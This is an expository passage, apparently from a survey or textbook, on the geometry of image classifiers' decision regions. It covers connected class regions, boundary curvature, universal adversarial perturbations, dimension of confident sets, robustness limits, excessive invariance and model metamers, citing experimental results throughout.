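Each path started from an ordinary test photograph. The researchers tried 1,000 pairs with each of three kinds of endpoint:

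- another photograph with the same label
- a photograph with a different label, moved into the class by a small targeted change
- an image of random values, moved into the class in the same way

The algorithm found a nearly straight path for each of the 3,000 pairs. A plane image that the classifier labels "car" after a tiny change can therefore be joined to images of real cars without leaving the car region, so the main car region extends to the altered image, which isn't in a separate pocket among the planes.

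If 1 in 300 pairs of one kind had no path, 1,000 successes in a row would occur less than 4 percent of the time. Separate pieces must therefore be rare among images chosen in these ways, but a piece would go unnoticed if it contained no test photograph and no search entered it. The algorithm also checks only sample points, so it could miss a thin strip with another label.

### Straight lines and blends

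CaffeNet's class regions are not convex, meaning that a straight line between two points in a region can leave it. In one example, the straight line between two images with the same label crossed four other class regions, but a slightly curved path avoided them. Fawzi and colleagues also blended images from the same class region in random proportions. About 80 percent of two-image blends kept the label, but blends of five or more images usually lost it.

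Yousefzadeh and O'Leary checked entire lines between images on their network for CIFAR-10 ships and planes. Among the test images of ships that the network classified correctly, 89 percent of the lines between two ships stayed entirely in the ship region. The least connected ship had such lines to 220 others, and a chain of these lines joined every pair. The chains turn only at real photographs, so they don't depend on altered images. However, this simplified two-class network was an easier test than CaffeNet. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary also call the ship region star-shaped, but their figures don't establish that it has a point connected to every other point in the region by a line that stays inside it.

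Along a straight line between two images that a classifier puts in the same class, the probability it gives that class tends to fall further if one image was altered to get that label than if both are unaltered. *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks* (Vrabel, Shem-Ur and colleagues, 2024) measured the lowest probability GoogLeNet gave the class anywhere on such lines. The median was about 17 percent for 5,000 pairs of photographs of the same class, and about 0.25 percent for another 5,000 pairs in which one image was an altered photograph of something else.

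A path could get around these barriers if the worst point on the line was moved, at right angles to the line, until the network was confident again. Between two photographs of jackfruit, one such detour was enough, and the original and adjusted midpoints look almost identical. The path from a golf ball to a revolver that had been altered so that GoogLeNet labeled it "golf ball" needed more detours. This may be partly because an image halfway between two golf balls shows only golf balls, while one halfway between a golf ball and the altered revolver also shows a faint revolver.

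A straight line between two unlike pictures can stay inside one class region if the endpoint is carefully chosen. In *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023) started from a photograph of a goose and moved towards one of a Scottish terrier. At each step, they left out the part of the movement along the gradient, so that the network's confidence hardly changed, and added a tiny correction in favour of "goose". The final picture looks like the terrier, but the network confidently labels it "goose".

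The network's confidence in "goose" also stayed high along the straight line from the goose to this picture. The same happened with other pairs of images, and with a robust network. Confidence collapsed even slightly beyond the end of the line, so the line ends at the edge of the goose region, right next to the photograph of the terrier. Each photograph's class region seems to extend from it along many such straight lines, almost reaching photographs of other classes.

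### Could the regions have been in pieces?

Some networks can't produce a class region in more than one piece. Nguyen, Mukkamala and Hein (2018), in *Neural Networks Should Be Wide Enough to Learn Disconnected Decision Regions*, prove this for networks that meet three conditions:

- No hidden layer has more units than the layer before it, starting from the number of inputs.
- The units use a function such as leaky ReLU, which keeps positive values and shrinks negative ones without setting them to zero.
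- The weights of each hidden layer have full rank, which means that none of its units merely repeats a combination of the others.

The proof works backwards from the last hidden layer. The logits are weighted sums of that layer's values, so flat surfaces separate the classes there and each class occupies a single convex piece. Tracing this piece back through a layer that meets the conditions can bend and stretch it but can't split it. A layer with more units than inputs can split it, because the inputs reach only a thin slice of the possible outputs, and a slice through a single piece can contain several separate pieces, just as a straight line across a horseshoe can cross it in two places.

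Nguyen and colleagues trained networks on points with two coordinates to recognise a class whose true region was in separate pieces. The network produced a connected region with two hidden units, but a third unit was enough to produce a disconnected one.

Typical image classifiers don't meet these conditions. A first layer with 64 filters expands the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 picture into 64 × 32 × 32 = 65,536 values. Many classifiers also use ordinary ReLU units, which set negative values to zero. Nguyen and colleagues give an example of a small ReLU network that meets the other conditions but has a disconnected region. The theorem therefore can't explain the paths in CaffeNet.

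Nguyen and colleagues showed how a connected region can cause small perturbations to change the label. They rotated one handwritten 1 to make two classes. One class contained nearly upright copies, tilted by at most 5 degrees, and the other contained copies tilted by 15 to 20 degrees to either side. They trained a network with 784 hidden units, as many as the image has pixels, so by the theorem the region for tilted 1s had to be connected.

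The region for tilted 1s had to pass around the upright ones to connect those tilted left with those tilted right. Nguyen and colleagues made a small change to an upright 1 so that the network labelled it "tilted", then drew straight lines from it to a 1 tilted left and a 1 tilted right. The network labelled every sample point on both lines "tilted" with high confidence, although many of the images look upright. They conclude that networks should have a layer wider than the input, so that a class region can have separate parts. But the results for CaffeNet suggest that a trained network won't necessarily form separate parts even if it can.

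Vrabel and colleagues think that class regions may be connected because pixel space has so many dimensions. If we divide pixel space into small cubes and label each one at random, each cube has many neighbors. A square on a flat sheet shares its sides with four others, while a cube in 3,072 dimensions shares its faces with 6,144. With ten equally likely labels, about 614 of these neighbors will have the same label as the cube, so cubes with the same label will almost always link up over long distances. The study of such links is called percolation theory.

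A real network doesn't label neighbouring cubes independently, and Vrabel and colleagues offer the idea as a conjecture with a sketch of a proof. They support it with a test on an untrained network with random weights. They computed two inputs that the network confidently placed in the same class, and joined them by a path of four segments along which the network stayed confident of that class. If the conjecture is right, a connected car region is no evidence that the network has learned what cars have in common.

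### Are there holes?

A ring is in one piece, but a rubber band that runs around it can't shrink to a point without leaving the ring. A connected region in which every loop can shrink to a point is called simply connected. Swaminathan and Akgün (2026), in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, tested this by trying to fill loops with surfaces. If a surface fills a loop and stays inside the region, the loop can shrink along it. Their method has five steps:

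1. Take four images with the same label and join them into a loop with Fawzi and colleagues' algorithm.
2. Stretch a surface across the loop by blending the four images in varying proportions.
3. Check the labels on a grid of points. If any label is wrong, divide the surface into four patches.
4. Wherever a new corner inside the loop has the wrong label, apply a small targeted change to correct it.
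5. Check and divide each patch in the same way, until it passes or its corners all have the right label and differ by at most about half a grey level per value.

If any patch still fails after 14 rounds of division, the loop counts as unresolved.

Swaminathan and Akgün tested six ImageNet networks, with one loop for each of the 1,000 labels. They filled all 6,000 loops in at most 10 rounds each. Some networks needed much more division than others. For Swin-T, 41.5 percent of the surfaces passed without any division, compared with 6.5 percent for DenseNet-121, whose surfaces needed 24,248 patches on average.

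They also compared trained and untrained networks on CIFAR-100. An untrained network gives almost every image the same label, so they first subtracted each class's average logit to get a variety of labels.

| Networks | Loops tested | Loops filled | Share of the first surface with the right label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained (two) | 2,000 | 2,000 | 82% |
| Untrained, adjusted (two) | 1,520 | 877 | 7% |

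The 643 unresolved loops don't prove that the untrained networks' regions have holes, because a longer search might have filled them. The adjustment also changes the regions, so we can't attribute the whole difference to training. But the comparison shows that having thousands of dimensions doesn't guarantee that the method will succeed.

A region with a known hole is a better check. Swaminathan and Akgün defined one that forms a ring in two dimensions and extends without limit in the other 3,070. When the hole had a radius of 12 grey levels, the method had not filled a loop around it by the last round, when 14,732 patches were still failing. A loop that didn't go around the hole needed only one patch. The method detected holes with a radius of half a grey level or more but missed those with a radius of a quarter or less, wrongly counting the loop as filled.

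Small holes in a real class region could be missed in the same way. Swaminathan and Akgün examined two of the filled surfaces more closely and found the wrong label at 6 of 8,450 points, all in patches that had been accepted because of their size. No finite number of samples can guarantee the labels between them. The loops also cover very little of each region. Each ImageNet network had one loop per label, through four images that it had placed in that class, so a loop elsewhere might be impossible to fill.

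Even a perfect test with loops would detect only some kinds of hole. A loop around a pole that runs through a whole block of glass can't shrink to a point, but a loop around a bubble inside the block can slip off the bubble and shrink. Likewise, an island of "plane" completely surrounded by the car region wouldn't stop a loop from shrinking, so finding such islands requires a different test.

### Close in a few directions

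A long line between two photographs often stays inside one class region, yet a tiny change to a photograph can lead out of it. To find out why, Fawzi and colleagues measured how the class boundaries of two networks, LeNet and NiN, curve near 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. They used DeepFool to find a boundary point near each image. The boundary at these points was almost flat in most directions and clearly curved in only a few.

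Many of the curved directions were the same for different images. The researchers extracted 200 shared directions from 100 training images, then measured how much of the length of various changes lay within them:

| Type of change | LeNet | NiN |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFool's label-changing perturbations | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Random noise | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Difference between two random images | 0.10 | 0.09 |

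By chance, about a quarter of a change's length should lie in these 200 of the 3,072 directions, as it does for random noise. The share is far larger for label-changing perturbations and far smaller for differences between images. (Lengths at right angles add as squares, so a share of 0.64 is 41 percent of the squared length, and the remaining 59 percent lies in other directions.) A line from one car image to another therefore runs mostly in directions the network hardly responds to. The car region may be long in those directions and very thin in a few others.

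This seems to conflict with Jetley and colleagues' finding that networks rely on the most-used directions to classify ordinary photographs, but a small share of a large difference can still matter. If two images are 10 apart, a share of 0.10 is a difference of 1, several times the length of a typical smallest change on an ordinary network.

The boundary also bends more one way than the other. For LeNet, the boundary's average curvature had one sign next to 97 percent of the original images and the opposite sign next to 96 percent of the altered copies. An altered image of a plane may belong to the same piece of the car region as real cars, but the boundary near it has a different shape from the boundary near real cars.

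Jetley and colleagues point out that the boundary of a ReLU network consists of flat facets, so its curvature at any single point is either zero or undefined. The boundary can still bend across many facets, like a dome built from flat panels, and this larger-scale curvature is the kind that matters here.

### One pattern for most photographs

If the boundary has a similar orientation around different photographs, a single pattern might push most of them across it. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) built such patterns from smallest changes. They went through 10,000 training photographs one by one. Whenever the current pattern failed to change a photograph's label, they added the smallest extra change that did, then scaled the pattern back if it exceeded a size limit.

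For each of six ImageNet networks, one pattern that altered pixel values by at most 10 grey levels changed the labels of 78 to 94 percent of 50,000 new photographs. When the limit was on L2 length instead, the patterns were about 4 percent as long as a typical image. They were about 20 times as long as DeepFool's average change to an individual photograph on GoogLeNet, but still hard to see. On CaffeNet, a pattern of this length changed 85 percent of labels, compared with 10 percent for random noise of the same length.

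Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues argue that if the boundaries near different photographs had unrelated orientations, a universal pattern would have to be about as long as the random noise needed to change labels, which is roughly ten times longer than the pattern they found. They collected the smallest changes for many photographs and identified the 100 directions that these changes shared most. A random pattern made from these directions changed the labels of nearly 38 percent of other photographs.

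*Robustness of classifiers to universal perturbations*, a 2017 follow-up, shows that universal patterns exist if the boundaries are flat and have similar orientations, and that very small ones exist if the boundaries curve around the photographs in shared directions. To see why curvature helps, suppose a flat boundary lies 1 unit ahead of an image. Moving sideways never reaches it. If the boundary is instead a circle of radius 5 whose centre is 4 units behind the image, the distance straight ahead is still 1, but moving sideways reaches the boundary after √(5² − 4²) = 3 units. If many photographs have boundaries that curve like this in the same sideways direction, one pattern of length 3 takes all of them across.

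The patterns also move images to some labels more often than others. For GoogLeNet, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues recorded which new label most images of each class received. The classes fell into separate groups, and most classes within a group moved to the same label. The researchers suggest that these dominant labels have especially large regions in pixel space. But the frog pattern that Jetley and colleagues found suggests that a label could also dominate because its logit responds strongly to the pattern, whatever the size of its region.

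### Does a second training run produce the same boundaries?

Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues, in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, compared the class regions of networks that differed only in their random starting values. They took flat slices of pixel space through three CIFAR-10 training images and recorded the label at 2,500 points on each slice. The table gives the average share of points on which two training runs agreed:

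| Network design | Agreement between runs | Accuracy on test images |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (convolutional) | 83.7% | 95.3% |
| VGG-19 (convolutional) | 80.9% | 93.1% |
| ViT (self-attention) | 75.1% | 75.5% |
| MLP-Mixer (neither) | 66.5% | 82.0% |

Two copies of ResNet-18 with this accuracy must agree on at least 90 percent of the test images, so they agree less often on blends between photographs than on photographs. An earlier measure, in *Understanding Deep Learning via Decision Boundary* (2022), compares training runs only at the data points, so it would not detect this difference.

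A network's design visibly affects its class regions. Different convolutional networks had similar boundaries, and wider ones were more consistent between runs. On one slice through images of an airplane, a frog and a bird, ViT and MLP-Mixer produced a car region in every run, while the convolutional networks did not, so that region evidently depends on the type of network as well as the training images.

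Some slices contained many separate fragments of the same class. Somepalli and colleagues saw the most fragments when 20 percent of the training labels were wrong and the network was only just large enough to fit them. The fragments differed from run to run. Fragments that are separate in a slice may still join up outside it, like tree branches that look separate in a horizontal cut but meet lower down, so this result is compatible with the evidence for connected regions.

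The slices reveal less about the nearest boundary, because they run along differences between photographs, and those differences barely extend in the directions in which Fawzi and colleagues found the boundary to be closest. Two copies of a network could therefore agree on most of a slice and still have quite different smallest changes. Crawford and colleagues' adversarial bugs, which work on only one copy, suggest that this is common. Sharpness-aware minimization, which made such bugs much rarer, also raised the agreement between ResNet-18 runs from 83.7 to 87.2 percent. With ordinary training, the smallest change may well lead to a stretch of boundary that exists in only one copy.

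## Why is almost every image close to every class?

On Carlini and Wagner's CIFAR-10 network, changes with an average L2 length of 0.51 moved photographs into even the hardest to reach of the nine other classes. For comparison, two images of random values typically lie about 22.6 apart. A photograph of a car is therefore close to all nine other class regions, and the fact that these regions seem to be connected doesn't explain why.

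*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) proposes that a network confidently assigns far more images to each class than people would. If the images it assigns to a class spread through almost all of pixel space, any photograph will be close to some of them.

### How large is the set of confident images?

Salvatore and colleagues consider the set of all images that the network assigns to a given class, such as "plane", with a probability above 0.9. To draw a sample from the set, they start from an image of random values and follow the gradient that raises the probability of "plane" until it passes 0.9, keeping all values between 0 and 1. They estimate the set's dimension in two ways, using up to a million samples per class.

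The participation ratio measures how many directions the samples spread along. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances of the samples along their main perpendicular directions, the ratio is

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

If the variance is equal in k directions and zero in all others, the result is k. Variances of 4, 1 and 1 give 36 / 18 = 2, which is less than 3 because one direction has most of the variance.

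The two-nearest-neighbour method estimates the dimension d of a set by comparing each sample's distance to its nearest neighbour with its distance to the second nearest. The second distance is more than twice the first with probability 1/2^d, which is half the time on a line but about once in a million in 20 dimensions. Salvatore and colleagues use this relationship to infer d from the observed distances. The number of samples needed for a reliable estimate grows exponentially with d, so the result is only a lower bound when d is large.

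For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 94.8 percent accuracy, the participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, and the neighbour estimate was at least 500. For real photographs of one class, the two measures were about 10 and 20. If each direction allowed two distinguishable settings, 20 directions would give about a million pictures, while 3,060 would give a 922-digit number of them. This is why Salvatore and colleagues call the mismatch with people exponential.

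An ordinary ImageNet network gave a similar result, with over 130,000 dimensions out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs. For CLIP, the set for each caption included only images whose similarity to the caption was at least 0.6, twice what photographs typically reach with a simple matching caption. The set for "a photo of a bedroom" had over 135,000 dimensions, and so did the set for a string of random letters.

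The participation ratio of 3,060 describes how the samples spread, not the dimension of the set of images with a probability above 0.9. If the probability varies continuously, that set has all 3,072 dimensions in every network, however robust, because an image with a probability of 0.91 stays above 0.9 after a small enough change in any direction. The samples began as noise, and a million images of pure noise would have a ratio of about 3,063, so the search on the ordinary network evidently left the noise almost as it was. A small change to almost any noise image therefore makes the network confident that it shows a plane or a cat.

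### From dimension to distance

To connect dimension with distance, Salvatore and colleagues replace the set with a filled ellipsoid of d dimensions, centred at a random point in a pixel space of D dimensions. The average squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is then approximately

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii.

The first term comes from the D − d directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent. In each one, the coordinates of the image and the ellipsoid's centre are two random numbers between 0 and 1, and the square of their difference averages 1/6, so the term is (D − d) / 6. With D = 3,072, this is 3,052 / 6, or about 509, for a set of 20 dimensions, and 12 / 6 = 2 for a set of 3,060. Taking square roots gives lengths of 22.6 and 1.4.

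The second term covers the directions in which the ellipsoid does extend. In those directions, the image typically lies √(d/6) from the centre, and if this distance exceeds R, the term adds the square of the excess. Salvatore and colleagues chose radii between 6 and 30, which give a full-dimensional ellipsoid roughly the volume they estimated for the ordinary network's set. With these radii, R is about 19.3. For d = 3,060, √(d/6) is 22.6, so the second term adds 3.3², or about 11. For d = 20, the distance is well below R, so the term is zero.

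The formula gives a squared distance of about 13 to the larger ellipsoid, but Salvatore and colleagues put it at about 50 for a full-dimensional one. The formula treats the ellipsoid as a sphere of radius R, ignoring its narrow directions, in which a random image often lies outside it. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, more than 20 times the average of 0.33 that Carlini and Wagner found for random targets. The model explains why larger sets are closer, but real class regions are much closer to photographs than an ellipsoid of the same dimension would be.

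Salvatore and colleagues acknowledge that dimension alone can't determine the distance from an image to a class. For example, a linear classifier's "plane" region has full dimension whether its boundary is 0.9 or 9 away from a photograph.

### Eighteen networks compared

If the explanation is right, more robust networks should have lower-dimensional sets, and these sets should be farther from a random image. Salvatore and colleagues found both trends across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, none of which had been trained to reduce their sets' dimension. The squared distance from a random image was close to zero for the highest-dimensional sets and about 600 for the lowest-dimensional ones.

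The table shows four of the networks. Its first column gives the share of test images each network still labels correctly after a search for harmful changes of up to 8 grey levels per value.

| Correct after the search | Participation ratio | What the samples look like |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | about 3,060 | Noise |
| 43.2% | 1,397 (dog) to 3,016 (frog) | Noise |
| 60.0% | 307 (dog), 289 (horse) | Recognisable for these classes |
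| 71.1% | 140 (horse), 133 (dog), 80 (deer) | Recognisable for these classes |

Even the most robust networks had an average participation ratio of about 250, roughly 25 times that of photographs, and most of their classes still produced unrecognisable samples. The directions in which their samples varied most matched those of real photographs only slightly better than chance. A smaller set therefore doesn't necessarily contain the right pictures.

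The measurements of dimension and distance come from the same searches, which weakens the evidence that one causes the other. A search that moves an image only a little gives a short distance and a sample that keeps the high dimension of noise. The threshold of 0.9 is also harder to reach in robust networks, which typically give correctly labelled test images a probability of only 60 to 70 percent, while ordinary networks often give them at least 95 percent. Most real photographs of horses may therefore fall outside a robust network's "horse" set, and a stricter threshold makes any set smaller and more distant.

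The starting image had little effect on the distances. When Salvatore and colleagues searched for "truck" starting from photographs of other classes, the distances were slightly shorter than those from noise but closely followed them. All the distances are upper bounds.

### A limit for every classifier

In thousands of dimensions, even a small region can be close to almost every image, an effect mathematicians call concentration of measure. This lets almost every image be close to all ten classes, even though the classes can't each fill most of pixel space, since no image can have a probability above 0.9 for two of them. For example, only about one in 1,000 noise images of CIFAR-10 size has an average value above 0.516. Yet a typical noise image, with an average of 0.5, passes that threshold if every value rises by 4 grey levels, a change with an L2 length of 0.89.

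Dai and Gifford (2021), in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, use it to prove a limit that holds for any classifier and for every class that contains at most half of all possible images. At most one class can be larger than that. For an image with n rows, n columns and h colour channels, the share of a class that can withstand every change to 2 + c√h·n values is less than

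2 exp(−2c²).

For a CIFAR-10 image, n is 32 and h is 3. Setting the share to 1 percent gives c = 1.63, and the number of values is 92. At least 99 percent of the images in such a class can therefore be moved out of it by changing at most 92 of their 3,072 values. For images of 224 by 224 pixels, the number is 634 out of 150,528, a much smaller fraction.

The proof treats every possible image as a point in a network, linked to the images that differ from it in one value. Any set of up to half the points grows quickly when we add its neighbours, then their neighbours, and so on. If most of a class lay many steps from the class's boundary, adding that many rounds of neighbours to those images would produce a set larger than the class, which is impossible because the set would still be inside the class.

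A limit on the number of changes that holds for all classifiers must grow at least in proportion to n. Dai and Gifford demonstrate this with a classifier that only checks whether the sum of all the values is above or below half the maximum possible sum. For most images, the number of changes needed to switch class grows in proportion to n.

Their bound for L2 distance and 256 grey levels is about 3.7 for 99 percent of possible CIFAR-10 images. This is 11 times the 0.33 that Carlini and Wagner found, so the theorem is consistent with networks far more robust than ordinary ones. It also counts all possible images equally, and nearly all of these are noise. Photographs make up such a tiny share that they could all be in the remaining 1 percent. The theorem covers only changes that move an image out of its class, so it doesn't guarantee that a small change can turn a "car" into a "plane".

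Dai and Gifford point out that the theorem applies to people too. They imagine someone who labels pictures but leaves those that look like static unlabelled. The labelled pictures make up less than half of all images, so most of them must be a small change away from an unlabelled image. Dai and Gifford connect this with line drawings, which add meaning by changing few pixels. A thin outline of a parachute, for example, is visible on top of a photograph and even on top of noise. The theorem therefore can't explain why the changes that affect networks look like nothing to people.

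### Errors in the data and in noise

Another line of work starts from the mistakes a classifier makes when no one searches for them. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained networks to tell apart points on two spheres with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3. In 500 dimensions, a network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million new ones. A search along the inner sphere still found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting point, although the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

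"Adversarial Spheres" proves that if a classifier gets a share μ of the inner sphere wrong, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error can be at most about z/√n. Here n is the number of dimensions, and z is the number of standard deviations above the mean that a normal variable exceeds with probability μ. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1 percent gives a limit of 2.33 / 22.4 = 0.10, and an error rate of one in a million gives 0.21, so making 10,000 times fewer errors only about doubles the limit. Sixty networks of three designs all came close to the limit for their error rates.

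Errors were avoidable even in high dimensions. With enough training points, simple quadratic networks learned to separate the spheres perfectly. When trained on a million points, the same kind of network got most of its 500 coefficients wrong, but random testing found no errors because the wrong coefficients balanced out for typical points. In fewer than 100 dimensions, the search found no errors.

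Photographs don't fill a sphere evenly, so their classifiers are less constrained than classifiers of points on a sphere. For handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1 percent of the images but lay at an average distance of 6.59. A real network with an error rate of 0.7 percent had errors at a distance of 1.3, much closer than its error rate required. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, also concludes that the sphere result probably doesn't explain practical cases by itself.

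Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, use errors on noisy copies of photographs instead of errors on clean ones. Suppose we add random noise with standard deviation σ to every value of a photograph, and the network mislabels a share μ of the copies. If the boundary is flat, its distance from the photograph is zσ, with z as above. For σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1 percent, the distance is 0.23. The noise has an L2 length of about 5.5 on a CIFAR-10 picture, so a 1 percent error rate at that distance implies that a perturbation less than a twentieth as long can change the label.

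On several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, projected gradient descent found distances close to this prediction for most images. The formula also predicts the distance to a specific class. One ImageNet network labelled 0.1 percent of the noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle". From that rate, the formula predicts a boundary with that class at a distance of 0.246, and a targeted search found one at 0.189. The adversarially trained network deviated the most from the formula, and its distances were longer than predicted.

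The flat boundary is an assumption, but Ford and colleagues also use a theorem that holds for a boundary of any shape. If a share μ of the noisy copies is mislabelled, and μ is below one half, then at least half of the copies lie within zσ of an error. The theorem applies to the noisy copies, not to the clean photograph at their centre.

### Where the explanations conflict

Dai and Gifford's limit is the same for every network with the same input size, so it can't explain why robust networks need larger changes than ordinary ones. The sphere result's implication that only fewer errors can make these changes larger doesn't hold for real photographs. Mądry and colleagues' robust CIFAR-10 network made more errors on normal test images than their ordinary one but withstood much larger changes.

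Ford and colleagues can explain that, because adversarial training reduced errors on noisy copies while increasing them on clean photographs. The exception they found is Mądry's network for handwritten digits, which resisted small changes but did no better on noisy images. They attribute this to the network's strongly non-linear behaviour, which is consistent with the thresholds in its first layer.

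Salvatore and colleagues argue that the dimension of a network's confident sets matters most, since it differs between networks and training can reduce it. They add that non-robust features alone wouldn't explain why the whole set shrinks in robust networks. But Ford and colleagues need only a few errors near a photograph and a fairly flat boundary to predict that a small change will cross that boundary. Their prediction doesn't depend on what the network does with images that look like static.

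We could test these two accounts against each other by training a network to give every class a low probability on pure noise, with the rest of its training unchanged. Searches from noise would then have to travel farther and would probably produce lower-dimensional samples. If the dimension is decisive, the smallest changes to photographs should become larger too. If Ford and colleagues are right, those changes should stay about the same size unless the network also makes fewer errors on noisy photographs.

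### Changes that leave the label alone

An oversized class region also contains images that don't belong to the class. A network's "car" region may include images that people would call planes, so an image of a car can be changed into one of a plane without changing the network's label. Researchers call this excessive invariance.

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, built a classifier that can run backwards. It turns an image into as many numbers as the image has pixel values, uses the first 1,000 as logits for the ImageNet classes, and ignores the rest. When they combined the logits from one photograph with the ignored numbers from another and ran the network backwards, the resulting picture looked like the second photograph but had exactly the logits of the first. This way, they could combine almost any image content with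 any set of logits.

The design was about as accurate as VGG19, a standard network, with an error rate of 29.5 percent against 28.7. A gradient search on ResNet152, which can't be run backwards, produced similar pictures with approximately matching logits.

Some of this freedom is unavoidable, because keeping ten logits fixed restricts at most ten of the 3,072 directions around a CIFAR-10 picture. That leaves at least 3,062 directions in which small steps don't affect the output, and it matters whether those steps change what people see. Jacobsen and colleagues blame the standard training loss, which rewards a network for finding enough evidence to predict the label but not for using all of it. As a remedy, they trained a second classifier to predict the label from the ignored numbers, and trained the network to prevent this.

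An ordinary network fails in the same way along the path that Balasubramanian and colleagues followed from an image of a goose to one that looks like a Scottish terrier. They note that the target photograph fully determines such a path.

### When robustness goes too far

Adversarial training can make this failure worse. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) consider the smallest change that makes people give an image a different label. A network that keeps its label under all changes up to some larger size must misclassify some of the altered images. Training with a smaller limit doesn't solve the problem, because some changes beyond that limit leave the object intact and may still mislead the network. Only a distance measure that matched human judgement would avoid this conflict, and they prove that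 constructing one is as hard as classifying every image correctly.

To test this, they altered handwritten digits without using any network. For each digit, a program looked for the most similar training image of another class, allowing small shifts and rotations, and moved the digit towards it within a limit. Forty people then labelled the results. The table shows how often two networks agreed with people on the images whose label had changed for people:

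| Change allowed | Images with a clear new label for people | Ordinary network agrees | Robust network agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small number of pixels | 55 of 100 | 80% | 56% |
| Up to 0.3 per value | 21 of 100 | 33% | 0% |
| Up to 0.4 per value | 37 of 100 | 51% | 16% |

The robust network had trained against changes of up to 0.3 per value, so only the middle row stays within that limit. The ordinary network agreed with people more often in every row. Among networks trained with different limits, those with larger limits agreed with people less.

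A further test used a network proven to label 87 percent of the test digits correctly and to keep those labels under any change of up to 0.4 to each pixel value. One of the researchers edited 50 digits by hand within that limit, and for 88 percent of them, at least 70 percent of the viewers agreed on a new digit. The network agreed with people on only 12 percent of the edited digits. The proof is correct, but it guarantees that the network keeps its old label even when an edit within the limit has turned the digit into a different one.

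Such a network can still be accurate on normal test images if it relies on cues that are too robust. In this collection, for example, the number of bright pixels helps identify an 8, and a change of 0.4 per value doesn't remove that cue. Tramèr and colleagues also trained networks on shifted and rotated digits. This made the networks agree with people more often, though still less often than an ordinary network did.

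The evidence for photographs is more limited. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple in an ImageNet photograph, using a change with an L2 length of 19. Random noise of that length is invisible. A network that ignored all changes of that size would have to classify the pineapple as a goldfinch. The robust ImageNet networks that Gaziv and colleagues used were trained to resist changes of length at most 10, which are probably too small to alter what most photographs show.

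### Images that are the same only to the network

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made images that a network treats as equivalent to a photograph. They recorded the photograph's activations in one layer, then adjusted an image of white noise until it produced nearly the same activations there. All later layers then respond nearly the same way, so the network gives both images the same label. They call the adjusted image a model metamer, after colours that look identical to people but consist of different mixtures of light.

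About 20 people per experiment sorted the metamers into 16 categories. Metamers from early layers closely resemble the photographs, and people recognised most of them. People did little better than guessing on metamers from the last layers of ten standard networks, and many of those images looked like noise. Results were similar for networks trained without labels and networks trained to rely less on texture.

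Adversarial training made the metamers easier to recognise. This does not necessarily contradict Tramèr and colleagues, because they measured something different. They made limited changes to digits and checked the final label, while Feather and colleagues placed no limit on the change and matched a whole layer. A robust network may ignore fewer large differences in its internal layers and still fail to change its label for too many small ones.

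Greater robustness did not reliably make the metamers even easier for people to recognise. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation between robustness and recognisability was weak and not statistically significant (0.31). Two variants of AlexNet were about equally robust, but people recognised the metamers of one much more often.

Other networks usually failed to recognise the metamers that people couldn't recognise, so much of what a network ignores seems specific to that network. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) supports this by showing that matching the late layers of several networks at once can produce natural-looking, recognisable pictures. Crawford and colleagues similarly got more informative changes by taking other copies of a network into account.

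### Why the smallest change can't reveal this

A picture that looks like a terrier but that a classifier labels "goose" can count as either kind of failure, and Jacobsen and colleagues point out that the only difference is the starting image. The picture is a tiny change from a nearby photograph of a terrier that wrongly alters the label, but it is also a large change from the original goose that wrongly leaves the label the same. A search for the smallest change to the goose that alters its label would not find this picture, because the label is still "goose".

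A simple linear example shows how the search can miss a feature that a network uses. Let u be the L2 length of a pair of wings painted onto a car, and v the amount of a faint texture. Suppose the plane logit minus the car logit is v − 0.3 for one network and 0.1u + v − 0.3 for another. The smallest change has a length of 0.300 for the network that doesn't use wings and 0.299 for the one that does, and both changes consist almost entirely of texture. Painting on the crude CIFAR-10 wings described earlier, which have a length of 7.7, raises the difference to 0.47 for the network that uses wings, so its prediction switches to "plane". The difference stays at −0.3 for the other network, which still predicts "car".

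The failure can also occur when the smallest change is large. Tramèr and colleagues' network with the guarantee needed changes of more than 0.4 per value to switch its label for most test digits, yet it kept its label while people saw one digit become another. To find such errors, we need people, or a second system whose labels we trust, to judge when the object has changed.
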